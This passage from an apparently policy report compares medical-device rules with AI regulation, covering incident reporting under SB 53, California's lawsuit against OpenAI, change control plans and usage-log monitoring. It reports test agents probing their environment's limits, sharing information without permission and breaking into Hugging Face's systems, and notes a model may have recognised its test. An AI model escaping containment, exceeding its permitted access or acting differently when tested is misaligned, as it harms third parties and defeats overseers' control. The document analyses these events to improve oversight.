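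A developer therefore has to judge whether an event signals a catastrophe before it knows whether to report it, even though the report is meant to help others make that judgement. Adopting the MDR's instruction to report in cases of doubt would be a simple improvement. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of unexpected events that could change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including events involving unreleased models. They would allow more time for less urgent reports, and warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments could lead companies to do fewer assessments. To prevent that, a regulator would have to require a minimum amount of testing as well as reports on the results.

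Even a mandatory incident report would stay largely confidential in California, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, neither of which was written for AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled such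 tests.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents, but those disclosures make the risk easier to foresee, at least in later tests.

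The two sides also describe the discovery differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff made the connection the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. The time of discovery matters for any deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, because a developer with poor monitoring gets more time.

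Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, the break-in was not an isolated failure. Trend reports would have given a regulator the total and a reason to ask whether it was rising.

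California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from those practices, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. For eighty violations, the two would owe at most $400,000 together, and the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than a penalty of that size. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

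A risk file for the test itself would have made the dispute about foreseeability easier to settle. OpenAI could have listed "an agent reaches the internet" as a hazard, named the controls against it and recorded how it tested them. A reviewer could then have asked about the signs from late May. Without such a file, a court has to use messages and logs to reconstruct what the company knew.

### Changes that need a new review

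OpenAI's tests differed from its public products in the safeguards, the amount of computation and the software around the model. Any of these can also change after release, so a developer needs a rule for when its earlier safety evidence stops being valid.

The manufacturer of a class III device needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. It would need approval to extend the dose app to children, but not to correct a spelling mistake in the app's help page.

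The FDA lets device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. For an AI-based device, the manufacturer describes the changes it plans, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications, which would require a new conformity assessment.

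The AI version of the dose app would suit such a plan. Its maker could retrain the model every year on new patient records. It would release the new version only if the doses were within 3 per cent of the pharmacists' on average and none of 3,000 test patients was given a double dose. If the new version failed either test, hospitals would keep the old one. Adding a second drug would fall outside the plan and require a new review.

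Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use may require an updated Model Report. If a planned change materially undermines the safety argument, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before customers receive the change. But the developer decides whether the argument still holds and does not need the AI Office's approval.

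Further training is the hardest of the three to cover in a plan, because it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and shared information without permission during a training run that contributed to its research model. A developer could agree to repeat a fixed set of tests after each round of training. Those tests would check the one number that the dose app produces, but for a general model they would check only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to include.

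New tools are easier to list, but they can matter as much as a new model. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how likely a model was to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the likelihood could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit if the model recognised the test, but a file that identified the product only by the model's parameters would not show the difference. A change control plan should therefore cover the tools, instructions and filters that the developer tested with the model.

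More computation can also turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. OpenAI reports that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible for the break-in, and that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Suppose customers can pay for ten times as much computation, and the model in the water company example then completes 38 per cent of the simulated attacks instead of 30. Adding the 17-point safety margin would give 55 per cent, which would put the model in tier 2 even though nobody had retrained it.

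A developer could set limits on all three in advance. It might allow small rounds of training, a named list of tools and up to €50 of computation per task, and promise a full assessment before exceeding any of these limits. Signatories already describe their plans for the next six months in the Model Report, so they would mainly have to add the limits and the tests. The AI Office would need a new power to approve the plan.

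### What usage logs can show

AI developers can collect much better data after release than most device manufacturers. Hospitals may not report a fault in an implant for years, as French regulators found in the PIP case. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, count blocked requests and look for similar attempts across thousands of accounts. It can monitor internal tests the same way. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring behind its investigation.

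The number of misuse cases a developer detects depends on both how much misuse occurs and how well its filter works. If it detects 60 cases in one year and 120 in the next, the number of attackers may have doubled, or the filter may have become twice as good. The developer can find out which by having testers secretly misuse the model through ordinary accounts. If the filter catches 12 of 40 such attempts, it detects about 30 per cent, so 60 detected cases suggest about 200 in total. Real attackers may hide better than the testers, which would make the total higher. A developer that has published its model's parameters cannot make even this estimate, because it has no logs of what people do with their own copies.

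Logs are most useful for checking the assumptions in a hazard file. In the water pump example, the developer assumed that 400 novices a year would ask for help with an attack. If the logs show 900, the developer should revise the risk estimate even though no pump has failed. Near misses during internal tests can be used the same way if staff record them and someone with the authority to stop the test reads the records.

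Device surveillance can rely on how often harms occur because most devices cause many small harms before, or instead of, a large one. A model that helps someone start an epidemic may do so without causing smaller harms first. Even if the risk of such an attack were as high as one in ten a year, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no attack in a given year. A clean record after release is therefore very weak evidence about this kind of harm, and the developer has to make its safety case before anyone, including its own testers, uses the model.
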